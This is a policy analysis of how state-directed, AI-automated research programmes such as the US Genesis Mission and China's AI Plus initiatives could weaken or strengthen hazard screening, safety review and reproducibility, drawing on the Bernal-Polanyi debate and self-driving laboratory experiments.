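# Oversight risks when states direct AI-automated science toward national priorities

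## Background: state-directed science, automated research and three checks on both

Governments pay for much of the world's scientific research, and people have argued for most of a century about how far governments should also steer it. In the arrangement most university scientists know, researchers propose their own projects and a funding agency chooses among them, largely on the advice of other scientists in the field. In a mission-oriented programme, a government sets a goal, usually with a deadline, and organises publicly funded research around it.

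Some governments have ordered their research agencies to automate science with artificial intelligence (AI) and direct it toward national goals. One example is the US Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy (DOE) runs. Under such orders, the state sets the direction and pace of research, and software makes choices that scientists used to make at the bench. Either change could affect the checks that catch dangerous or mistaken work, including screening for harmful uses, replication by other scientists, and safety review.

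### Missions, plans and proposals

The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines a mission-oriented policy as a co-ordinated package of measures that mobilises science and technology for "well-defined objectives related to a societal challenge, within a defined time frame". The package can extend from basic research to sales. The government sets the objectives, but scientists still have to find out what is true as they pursue them.

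In centrally planned science, the state goes much further and decides research topics, posts and often the accepted conclusions across whole fields, as the Soviet Union did when it shut down genetics for decades. A scientist who thinks a mission has got something wrong can usually publish the objection and look for money elsewhere, but under central planning the same authority controls the job, the laboratory and the journal. However, an agency that is the only serious funder in a field has some of a planner's power, whatever its legal form.

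The OECD advises that a mission approach can suit almost any challenge area, but generally not purely economic aims or "horizontal" ones such as strengthening the research system. By that standard, a national order to automate research is an awkward fit unless it also names particular problems for the automated laboratories to solve.

### Bernal's case for planning and Polanyi's reply

The classic dispute over state direction of science began in Britain just before the Second World War. J. D. Bernal, an Irish-born crystallographer and communist, set out his position in the essay *The Social Function of Science* (1938) and in a book of the same name a year later. He argued that hunger, war and most disease continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. He believed that a serious, well-funded scientific effort could deal with other evils that only seemed beyond remedy, including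 the remaining disease and the need for anyone to do unpleasant work. He also argued that science with no sense of its social purpose would become a tool in other people's hands. Pielke (2014) writes in *In Retrospect* that Bernal saw usefulness as the central objective of science and held up the Soviet Union as a state where science was fulfilling its proper function.

Bernal also criticized unplanned science. In passages from the book reprinted in *How Much Does the Scientific Ecosystem Change over Time?* (2025), he objected that a researcher's future depended on the "number and bulk" of publications as well as their excellence, which filled the literature with "masses of useless papers". Priorities, meanwhile, could change because somebody who knew the Prime Minister made a suggestion. On this view, science already had a direction for which nobody was accountable.

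Bernal did not think scientists should simply obey. "Not orders, but advice, determine action", he wrote of scientific collaboration, and he added that facts do not change to suit our desires. But his essay does not explain what happens when the planners' views conflict with the facts. That omission became a problem for him in the case of Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose rejection of genetics became Soviet doctrine. Even Sheehan, who defends Bernal's politics in *J D Bernal*, concedes that Bernal knew of the clash between Lysenko and the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov and did not seem to grasp how serious it was.

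Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at Manchester, was Bernal's main opponent. According to Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, a 1935 trip to the Soviet Union had made a strong impression on him, and Bernal's book prompted him to start the debate. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962), his best-known statement of the case, compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. The helpers work fastest in sight of one another, because each piece one of them fits shows the others what has become possible. Published results do the same for scientists. If a single authority directed all the helpers, Polanyi argues, the group could do no better than the one person in charge.

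From this, Polanyi concluded that planning could not direct science: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His evidence was a radio programme in January 1945, on which he and Bertrand Russell could not think of a single technical use for relativity. The atomic bomb followed within months. The episode shows how badly experts foresee applications, but it is odd evidence against planning, because the bomb came out of an enormous government project with a fixed goal. Polanyi did exclude the work of government and industrial laboratories from his argument, and he allowed that scientists might willingly serve public aims in an emergency. His argument is therefore much stronger for basic research than for the applied goals that most missions pursue.

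The essay also explains how science catches its mistakes, which matters more for judging state programmes. Polanyi argued that each scientist can judge only a small area of science and the areas next to it, but that these areas of judgement overlap and together cover all of science. Scientists have authority over one another, with nobody above them, and they exercise it when they referee papers, fill posts, review textbooks and advise on grants. He admitted that scientific opinion is sometimes wrong and can suppress original work for a time, but he thought the risk worth taking.

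That mechanism does not rule out public money. On Fehér's reading of Polanyi, the state has a duty to protect and subsidise science while scientific opinion runs it. Strictly, a government could also pick the topic, so long as people outside the programme still judge the results. But the mechanism works only if others can see the results and there are critics whose careers do not depend on the programme's success. Cost also limits what a state can fund. Bernal and Mackay (1966) pointed out that US federal spending on science could not keep doubling every few years, so somebody would have to choose between expensive projects and would need criteria for choosing. That seems right, and the open question is how a state can choose the goals of research without also controlling how the results are judged.

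### How an autonomous laboratory works

In AI-automated research, AI systems choose, run or interpret experiments with little human work at each step. Its physical form is the autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory, where software selects the next experiment and robots carry it out. The *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) describes automated hardware that does the physical work, together with digital tools that make predictions, propose experiments and update their estimates. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) found that the most capable of these laboratories now automate nearly the whole scientific method.

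The work runs in a loop. People set a goal, such as the highest yield of some compound. Software proposes an experiment that looks likely to help, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and instruments measure the result. The software then interprets the measurement and uses it to pick the next experiment, until the goal is reached or the budget runs out.

A recent experiment shows how automation shrinks the human role in research. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the step from analysing one result to designing the next experiment, which they note normally needs a person every time. The task was to find which of six oxidant systems, each at four strengths, produced the most of an organic dye. The agent proposed the set of reactions, and chemists reviewed it. A researcher then approved a list of limits once, covering the objective,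 the instrument method, the number of measurements and the samples the agent could touch. After that, the agent decided what to measure next and interpreted the readings. It submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results over 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which no researcher sent it a message.

The agent mostly did well. It flagged failed samples, and three organic chemists judged its identification of the product consistent with the evidence. When it tried to run a measurement that the researcher had not yet switched on, the software refused. But the approved limits could be changed outside the interface. About twenty minutes after approving them, the researcher wanted every sample measured and raised the cap from 20 measurements to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the researcher edited the record directly. Liu and colleagues report this as a weakness.

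They also ran each reaction only once. The winning oxidant beat the next best by more than a factor of ten, so a repeat would probably not change the winner, but three of the runners-up were too close to rank. The agent controlled only the measurement of finished reactions on a plate. A laboratory that also lets software make new substances gives it more control.

In an ordinary laboratory, people check the work at nearly every stage. Someone reads the proposed experiment before anyone runs it, someone is usually in the room while it runs, and someone questions a strange result before building on it. When the whole cycle is automated, a person approves the campaign of experiments at the start, and the later checks become optional. Safety engineers worry most about losing the person in the room. *Safe-SDL* (2026) observes that ordinary laboratory safety assumes a trained human who recognises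 the signs of a runaway reaction or contamination and steps in. Without that person, designers have to build the same knowledge into the system.

*Safe-SDL* proposes a way to keep an AI-run laboratory within safe limits. Engineers describe the state of the laboratory, x, by its temperatures, pressures, positions and so on, and define a function h(x) that is positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. Before a command from the AI reaches a machine, a controller checks whether it would push h(x) below zero. If it would, the controller substitutes the closest safe command; otherwise, the command passes unchanged. This can work very well for hazards such as overheating or colliding robot arms, but it cannot help with hazards that nobody thought to include in h.

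Other designers of these systems keep people involved for related reasons. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) requires institutional approval and on-site training on top of its software controls, and *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) leaves ambiguous results and the overall direction of research to human judgement. However, at the top level of the automation scale in *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry*, the laboratory resolves even safety hazards without people.

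### Three checks and who performs them

Hazard screening means checking a project, an order or a user for dual-use danger before work goes ahead. Dual-use research, such as a study of how a virus spreads, has results that could be used for both good and harm. Screening usually begins with the researcher, who sometimes signs an attestation stating whether the project falls under a rule. Funders and university committees may look next, and companies that sell made-to-order DNA may check the order and the customer. Coverage is patchy. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that biosafety and ethics committees formally take on screening and include standard questions in their application forms, which suggests that not all of them do so already.

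In a safety review, someone able to delay or stop the work assesses the risk of accidents to workers, the public and the environment. For engineered genetic material in the United States, the lead researcher makes the first risk assessment and proposes a level of containment, as *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* explains. An institutional biosafety committee of at least five people then judges the assessment. At least two members must come from the local community and have no tie to the institution. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* traces these committees to federal guidelines of 1976. Chemical, radiation and machinery hazards usually go to an institution's own safety staff. Full independent review is review by a body that neither runs the programme nor answers to those who do. Little safety review of these kinds meets that standard, since most of a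 biosafety committee may work for the institution it is judging.

Reproducibility is whether others can repeat a study, or reanalyse its data, and get the same result. No one is responsible for checking it. Referees rarely redo experiments, so the test comes when another laboratory cares enough to try. Polanyi describes experiments, published by Lord Rayleigh in 1947, that would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission if they had been right. Physicists could find no fault in them, but did not believe them and did not bother to repeat them. Polanyi thought physics lost nothing as a result. The story shows how much science relies on experts' sense of what is plausible to correct errors, and experts can apply that sense only to results they read.

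The checks also differ in timing. A false result can be corrected even after it has done damage for years. Hazard screening and safety review have to work beforehand, because nobody can recall a released pathogen or a published recipe for one.

### How a mandate might weaken or strengthen the checks

A government mandate could weaken these checks in at least four ways and strengthen them in two. All six are hypotheses, and they can be tested against a fair number of cases from the history of state programmes.

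The most obvious worry is that a fixed deadline makes time spent on review look like delay, so managers may shorten the review or start work before it ends. Axios' *Self-driving labs are the new AI asset* (2024) reported that some researchers were already asking whether the pressure to produce was leading scientists to adopt the technology too early. A programme that met its deadline with review intact, perhaps by paying for more reviewers, would be evidence against this hypothesis.

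An agency may also face a promoter-regulator conflict, meaning that it is responsible for both advancing a technology and policing its safety. This can matter even when everyone acts in good faith, because an official who halts a project also sets back the agency's own programme and may reasonably expect colleagues to notice.

Secrecy cuts off the outside critics on whom Polanyi's mechanism depends. It is sometimes justified, since publishing a method for making a germ more dangerous is itself a hazard. Classifying a study can therefore help with hazard screening but prevent outsiders from reproducing its results.

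Automated research can also run day and night, producing more projects than human committees can review carefully. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* already treats oversight fatigue as a problem, and suggests quick review for low-risk projects so that reviewers can concentrate on the dangerous ones. That helps only if someone sorts the projects correctly, and if there are enough of them, software may end up doing the sorting too.

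Funding can also secure compliance, however. The US guidelines on engineered genetic material do not have the force of regulation, and Congress passed none of the bills that would have regulated the field, but funding terms make the guidelines binding. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution that takes any federal money for such research must follow the guidelines in all its research of this kind, including projects that the government does not fund. A large national programme could use similar terms to extend review to many laboratories. But an agency that can write such terms can usually relax them too.

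Common standards could particularly help with reproducibility. Liu and colleagues built a system that stores, in order, the agent's instructions to its tools and the results. They later used archived measurements to test how the agent would have chosen under tighter limits. If a government required such records from every laboratory it funded, outsiders might be able to check automated work more easily than a handwritten notebook. But a flaw in the common standard would affect every laboratory that used it.

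To compare programmes as different as a wartime weapons project and a robot chemistry laboratory, it helps to ask the same five questions of each:

1. Who set the date? A deadline that comes from a technical estimate is easier to move than one a head of government has announced.
2. Who reviewed the work, and did they answer to the people running it?
3. Could the reviewer stop the work, or only advise?
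4. Could outsiders see the work and repeat it? Access to a paper is of limited use without the data, the materials and the software behind it.
5. How long did correction take, counting from the first credible warning to the point where somebody with authority acted on it?

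## The Genesis Mission: what the order requires and what it leaves out

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order sets out what DOE must build and by when, and what it must report afterwards. It has detailed requirements for protecting the programme's data and models from spies and hackers, but none for screening projects for dual-use hazards, replicating results or reviewing laboratory safety. Those checks therefore depend on whatever other rules apply.

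### The Manhattan Project comparison

The order describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the atomic bomb. The comparison has some basis, since the Mission relies on DOE's national laboratories, which grew out of the wartime project. But the Manhattan Project had one product, and nobody could doubt whether it worked. The order requires at least 20 "challenges of national importance", in fields that include biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors. For many of these challenges, it could take years to find out whether a result is right.

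Naming specific problems brings the Mission closer to the OECD's idea of a mission, but its goals have since grown. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reports that they now include doubling the productivity and impact of American research and development. The OECD generally advises against horizontal aims of this kind. This one is also hard to measure honestly, because a count of papers or prototypes goes up whether or not the results hold.

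The Secretary of Energy runs the Mission within DOE and sets its priorities, while the President's science adviser leads the work across agencies. The Secretary may appoint a senior political official to manage daily operations. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the Mission. The Secretary also writes the annual report on the Mission's progress, and the order gives no outside body a role in judging it. DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

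*The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, points out that an executive order cannot create new funding or legal authority. The analysis treats most of the first year's tasks as planning and coordination, and the cooperation between agencies as more of an aspiration than a command.

### The Platform and its agents

The main thing DOE has to build is the American Science and Security Platform. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing with scientific datasets, AI models trained for particular sciences, and tools for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation and manufacturing". The datasets can be public, proprietary or generated by computer.

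AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps toward a goal, are central to the design. Under the order, they would "explore design spaces, evaluate experimental outcomes, and automate workflows". They would help choose experiments and judge the results, the same loop as in Liu and colleagues' dye experiment but on a national scale. The order leaves DOE and its laboratories to decide where a person must approve a step.

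The cloud system underneath the Platform lets researchers control scientific instruments as well as train models and share data, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Genesis Mission* page. A mistake by an agent with that access could damage equipment or hurt someone.

One provision could help with reproducibility. When DOE chooses its first datasets and models, it must address "provenance tracking", which means recording where data came from and what happened to it. Scientists need that record to reanalyse a result, but the order does not require anyone to do the reanalysis or to give outsiders the data.

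### The deadlines, and whether DOE met them

The order sets these dates for DOE, counted from the day the President signed it:

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send the White House a list of at least 20 challenges |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify the computing, storage and networking available |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely |
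| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working capability on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 (1 year) | Report to the President, and again every year |

The President set these dates, but DOE only has to "seek to" demonstrate the Platform, and only as far as its funding allows.

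DOE appears to have kept roughly to the timetable where its progress was visible. It published 26 challenges on 12 February, as Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. The first deadline, nearly three weeks earlier, was for sending the list to the White House, so DOE may well have met it. The order then gave the White House 30 days to coordinate an expanded list with other agencies. The White House announced government-wide challenges in July, although it may have settled an internal version sooner.

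DOE has two candidates for meeting the August deadline. The first is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons, designed with AI and partly 3D-printed. On 24 June, NNSA (2026) called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". The second is a video that DOE showed at a Genesis summit in Washington on 22 July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes delays and false starts beforehand, and some disappointment in the audience that the demonstration was pre-recorded. DOE can reasonably claim to have met the deadline, but neither event gave outsiders much chance to test the Platform.

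The review of robotic laboratories matters most for safety. It was due on the day of the summit and had to cover the "technical and operational standards needed" for AI-directed experiments. The order does not specify what those standards should address, so they could include when a robot must stop or who may override it, or they could cover only file formats and connectors. DOE's timetable put the review a month before the deadline for a working Platform, which left little time to write new standards first.

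The order does not require DOE to publish the review or the annual report, which goes to the President through the science adviser and the budget office. DOE could therefore complete both on time and in full without the public learning whether it had found a safety problem.

### Why security is different from safety

The order sets fairly strict protections. DOE must run the Platform under the rules for classified information, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity. Outside collaborators must also comply with privacy and export-control rules, and DOE must set "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users. These requirements make sense for a system that holds weapons data and valuable commercial secrets.

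But these measures mostly protect the work from outsiders, and an experiment can go wrong without one. Suppose a fully vetted chemist meets every security requirement and sets an agent to find a better battery electrolyte. The agent could still pick a mixture that catches fire, or misread an instrument and report a compound that never existed. If the goal were a modified virus, the project could create something dangerous even if nothing were stolen.

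Gil's early account of the Mission's safeguards had the same emphasis. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026), he said that every part of the programme had a "red-team, blue-team element", in which some staff use AI to attack the system and others use it to defend. Such exercises can find ways for an intruder to take over an agent, which is a real danger if the agent controls instruments. Checking whether an authorised agent makes bad decisions requires different tests.

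Security and hazard screening overlap. Vetting users could keep someone with bad intentions away from a powerful biological model, and export controls restrict the transfer of some dangerous materials and knowledge. However, vetting a person once reveals little about the projects they will propose later. Most researchers whose work turns out to have dangerous uses would presumably pass the vetting.

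Secrecy also makes results harder to reproduce. The order adds commercial secrecy by requiring DOE to write policies on trade secrets for discoveries from AI-directed experiments. A company might have good business reasons to withhold the details another laboratory would need to reproduce its results.

The annual report follows the same pattern. Its six headings cover the Platform's status, its integration across laboratories, its users and their training, research outcomes, partnerships with industry, and any further authority or support the Mission needs. None is specifically for accidents, near misses, failed replications or projects that reviewers stopped. The Secretary could report these under research outcomes or further needs, but the examples given for outcomes are scientific advances, publications and prototypes.

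### Do existing rules fill the gaps?

A defender of the order could answer that it did not need to mention these checks, because executive orders do not normally restate every rule that applies, and omitting a rule does not repeal it. The order repeatedly requires DOE to act "consistent with applicable law" and leaves other agencies' legal powers intact. A university that engineers a microbe with Mission money would still need its biosafety committee, and a technician at a national laboratory would still work under DOE's safety directives.

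This is a good answer for laboratory safety, where DOE already had detailed directives, although the executive branch can revise them while the Mission is under way. It was less convincing for biology when the order came out. Sokhansanj and Arnold noted in December 2025 that the government had withdrawn its 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens and had not yet replaced it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Agriculture had stopped funding gain-of-function work. A promised update to the rules for screening DNA orders was also unfinished. A new biological research policy followed in 2026, but the applicable rules were incomplete for the Mission's first months.

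This gap mattered because biology was part of the plan from the start. The trade publication ExecutiveGov lists among the Mission's projects OPAL, in which Berkeley Lab leads work on autonomous laboratories for biological design. Such work can be harmless, but before the automated experiments begin, someone should ask what else the designs could do.

The defender's answer does not work for reproducibility because there was no existing requirement for the order to preserve. If DOE wants independent replication of the Mission's results, it will have to request and fund it.

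### The first year's money and projects

DOE moved quickly, and in December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). It also signed agreements with 24 outside organisations, including Anthropic, Oracle and NVIDIA. In March 2026 it opened a competition worth about $293 million.

The competition drew more than 5,000 proposals. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil called this the largest response in DOE's history, about two and a half times the previous record. Applications for the smaller grants closed on 1 May, and DOE announced 278 selections on 22 July, less than twelve weeks later. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 168 projects led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19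 by companies and 4 by nonprofit organisations. The largest is a $60 million nuclear energy project meant to deliver facilities "faster and safer" and cut their operating costs.

That is a lot of proposals to judge in a short time. DOE may still have judged them well, and reviewers of scientific merit do not usually review laboratory safety. Selection was also only the start of a negotiation, during which DOE could still withdraw an offer or, if it chose to, settle questions about hazards.

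Also in July, the White House extended the Mission to more than 15 agencies, with over $5 billion in commitments. The total combines contributions from many agencies and is not a new appropriation from Congress. Several of the challenges in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) bear directly on oversight:

- DOE, NIST (the federal standards institute) and two other agencies will build autonomous laboratories that scientists can "run and replicate from anywhere in the country".
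- The Department of War and NNSA will use AI agents to compress the "design, testing, and certification" of weapon components, both conventional and nuclear.
- Six agencies will use AI to detect biological threats early and trace where they came from.

The first of these could do a lot for reproducibility, because a laboratory in another state could repeat an experiment with little effort by running the same instructions on the same kind of robot. Repeating the experiment would mainly catch mistakes in the original run, such as a contaminated sample. If both laboratories use the same faulty software to interpret their measurements, they will get the same wrong answer.

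The plan for weapon components is a clearer case of pressure on a check, because certification is when someone confirms that a part will work as intended. Good simulations might make certification both faster and more thorough. But the plan's goal includes shortening it, so it matters a great deal who decides that the faster version is good enough.

In October, DOE added 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total, and six smaller ones. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the sum of the July and October figures. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) One of the larger projects will develop AI to design and run particle accelerators autonomously. Another will build tools for designing enzymes, and a third will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold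 to help engineer crops and microbes. The stated aims are all peaceful, but tools for biological design are a standard example of dual-use research.

### What the funding terms reward

The Department of Energy (DOE) gives each first-phase team in the competition between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). After six months, DOE decides whether the team can compete for a second phase, worth roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years. Only a small fraction will get second-phase funding, and first-phase projects that DOE does not select will end.

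The decision depends on "AI advantage", meaning evidence that AI is on course to transform the research. The team itself supplies the quantitative assessment. DOE's description of the decision mentions neither replication by another group nor the safety of the work. Teams can ask for up to three more months to finish planned tasks such as experiments, but a team that spent two of its six months checking a promising result would still risk its future.

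The projects may still have to meet safety conditions, because federal grants normally come with standard terms and the call for proposals has its own chapter of administrative and national policy requirements. But according to the call, which Grantable's *The Genesis Mission* reproduces, none of its administrative provisions apply to DOE's national laboratories, which work under their own contracts with the department. Members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, a group of outside partners, receive money through a more flexible kind of agreement, to which the provisions may not apply either.

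The arrangement is a missed chance to hold every project to the same requirements for biosafety, record-keeping and human approval of what agents do. The laboratories' contracts may well be stricter than an ordinary grant, and DOE can include any safety term it wants in a flexible agreement. But an outsider would have to look at several kinds of agreement to find out what protects the public from any given project.

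*The Genesis Mission Platform*, a DOE page, describes an instrument that "rapidly turns ideas into trustworthy scientific output", but does not explain how anyone will check that the output is trustworthy. The July video stressed how easy it was to start: "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working." Easy access helps researchers, and a single login could give DOE a useful record of who used what. But easy access also makes the choice of what to check at login more important, because many users may not face another check for some time.

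### Gil's account and the dispute over research funds

In interviews in November 2026, Gil called the Mission a "decade-long endeavor", which is rather different from a wartime crash programme. He told Wilkinson that after its first year the Mission was "making good progress" but was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". The consortium had grown from about 40 organisations in July to around 70, and industry had committed $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to models.

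Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A draft Senate bill would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. In late November, lawmakers had not agreed on a final figure.

The Mission has little dedicated money and has had to draw on existing budgets, which has led to a dispute over whether it is taking funds from other research. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. DOE said from the start that it would pay for the $293 million competition out of "prior and current fiscal year funds". This does not settle the dispute, because money can come from an existing budget without displacing research that DOE had already planned. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at OSTP, said in Tech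 Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the Mission should be one part of federal research and should not replace the work of other agencies.

The dispute matters for oversight as well as budgets, because scientists outside the Mission need money to repeat its work. If their grants shrink while the Mission grows, there will be more automated results and fewer people with the means and independence to question them.

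### The Mission as a chance to build oversight

Despite these omissions, Sokhansanj and Arnold argue that the Mission gives the government a reason to modernise its oversight and a good place to do it. DOE has the laboratories, the computers and experience of running large scientific facilities. By building an automated research system itself, it would learn how such systems work, which would help it govern them. They also think the Mission could prompt new guidance on dual-use research, and perhaps legislation.

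There are good arguments for this. A regulator that has never operated an autonomous laboratory would struggle to write sensible rules for one. DOE also controls access to resources that researchers want. It already has to vet users, and it could probably ask them to show that a biosafety committee had approved their project, or to keep a complete log of what their agents did. That would give it influence over researchers who do not depend on its grants.

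But this is an argument about what the government could do, and the order does not require DOE to do it. Sokhansanj and Arnold also identify a problem that DOE would find hard to solve alone. Federal rules clearly cover federally funded research, but they may not cover a company that takes a model or dataset from the Platform and runs experiments with its own money, and they may not cover private automated laboratories at all. Companies already make up 157 of the 342 institutions in the projects DOE selected in July, so one could easily use the Platform's models or data in experiments it funds itself.

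Congress could address some of this. Gil told Axios that he wants a bipartisan law to make the Mission permanent. Such a law could also fund independent reviewers and extend safety requirements to private laboratories that use federal models. The President can't do either without money and authority from Congress.

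## China's state programme for AI in research, with European comparisons

China's Communist Party can set a goal for ministries, funding agencies, provinces and state laboratories at once, whereas a US president depends on Congress. The Party expects each of these bodies to write a plan for meeting the goal. China therefore has a national policy on AI in research and many local versions of it, rather than a single equivalent of the Genesis Mission. The same government also wrote the accompanying ethics and biosafety rules.

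### The national goals

The policy starts with the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus opinions. Opinions from the State Council, China's cabinet, are instructions to every ministry and province. The AI Plus opinions cover six fields, the first of which is science and technology. To speed up the "zero to one" stage of discovery, they call on research bodies to build large scientific models and shared datasets and fit AI to major research facilities.

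The numerical targets cover adoption, not discoveries. AI agents and new smart devices should pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Under the opinions, officials are also to refine ethics codes and guard against safety risks from opaque models, bias and hallucinations (false output that looks plausible). The opinions do not mention dual-use research or replication.

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, with a promise of "extraordinary measures" in AI and other frontier fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan repeats the AI Plus goals for science and pairs AI with subjects including the life sciences and new materials. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists gene editing, "artificial life system synthesis" and software for bioengineering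 design among the biology priorities. Automated research would most need hazard screening in these areas.

### From a national goal to a laboratory

Funding is the state's most direct way to steer research. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the country's main funder of basic research. NSFC's *Notice on Project Applications and Completion for 2026* (2026) places the foundation's work under the leadership of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, and ties it to the goal of making China a scientific power by 2035. The notice also invites applications for ordinary grants, for which scientists propose their own topics, so the system is far from Soviet central planning.

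The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) and the science ministry launched a joint initiative on AI-driven research in March 2023. Goodrich (2026), in *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy*, describes the national effort as largely led by scientists, and says government bodies added a bureaucracy later. Some of the money funds work on known weaknesses in the tools. The *2026 Project Guide for the Major Research Plan on Explainable and General Next-Generation AI Methods* (2026) starts from deep learning's poor robustness and the difficulty of explaining its output. Individual grants can be fairly modest, as the University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) noted about an NSFC call covering fusion and biomanufacturing.

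The national AI major project is much more prescriptive. The project office's *Guide to the First Batch of Open Projects for 2026* offers funding for up to 18 "scientific agents", AI systems that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results. They would work in nine areas, among them drug development and crop breeding. Within two years, an agent must:

- succeed at least 95% of the time on the main tasks in its field
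- raise research efficiency by at least 200%
- attract at least 30,000 scientific users
- produce at least five scientific breakthroughs.

The quota of five breakthroughs is probably the clearest threat to reproducibility in any of these documents. Teams cannot schedule real breakthroughs, so the quota encourages them to apply the label to lesser results, which they can usually find. The guide does not specify who decides what counts as a breakthrough. Requiring another laboratory to repeat each result before it counted would greatly change the incentive.

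The same guide also provides funding for three competing teams to build tools that catch AI's scientific errors, such as invented citations, contaminated data and impossible experiments. The tools must detect at least 90% of false citations and cut average hallucination rates in core uses by at least 15%. The Genesis order has nothing this specific on AI error. However, comparing a new result with existing knowledge cannot show whether laboratory tests would confirm it, and the guide does not list dual-use hazards among the risks.

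Provinces and cities pursue the national goal through their own plans. The *2026 Basic Research Programme Guide* (2026), from Jiangsu province's science and finance departments, offers up to 5 million yuan for a basic research project and encourages AI-driven work. In Lianyungang, a port city in Jiangsu, the science bureau's *"AI + Scientific Research" Action Plan* (2026) aims for 100 key technologies, 100 technology companies and 10 innovation platforms during the five-year period. The Chongqing municipal government's *"AI Plus" Action Plan* (2025) brings the national 70% adoption target forward by a year, to 2026.

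Local officials have career reasons to promise numbers like these. Under the Five-Year Plan, regions and departments must report to the Party's Central Committee on how they are meeting its goals, and the Party assesses officials' performance. To limit the damage, the plan promises scientists more say over technical routes and budgets, and calls for a research environment that tolerates failure. Under the plan, reviewers should judge basic research on originality and academic value, and applied research mainly on feedback from users and the market, but neither standard requires anyone to have repeated the result.

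State laboratories are easier to direct. The plan describes a "mission-driven, task-oriented" national laboratory system. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs a large network of state institutes, has built shared AI tools for its researchers. China Daily reported that one of these tools, ScienceOne 100, is meant to replace fragmented research with work on a common platform.

Beijing's city government wants to make autonomous laboratories the "core platforms" for changing how research works. The *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) names six priority fields, including the life sciences. It promises development standards and tiered evaluation, but does not mention biosafety or ethics review. Many of the laboratories do not exist yet. CASAD's *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform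 of Research* (2026) reports that one leading Beijing institute expects engineering breakthroughs in its intelligent laboratories between late 2026 and 2027.

An industry alliance for autonomous laboratories started in Beijing in July with more than 100 prospective members. They include instrument makers, standards institutes and certification bodies, according to the city's *China's First Autonomous Laboratory Alliance Launched in Beijing* (2026). Shared standards could help with reproducibility, but a certification body that joins an alliance to promote a product has a mild conflict of interest between promoting the product and certifying it.

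### He Jiankui and the rules that followed

One scandal strongly influenced China's present ethics rules. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to try to disable the CCR5 gene and make the girls resistant to HIV. The girls could pass any editing mistake to their children, and doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection from an HIV-positive father.

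Chinese government guidelines from 2003 prohibited the use of gene-edited embryos for reproduction but carried no serious penalty. He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, had a form showing approval from a hospital ethics committee. Investigators for Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that he had forged ethics review documents. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

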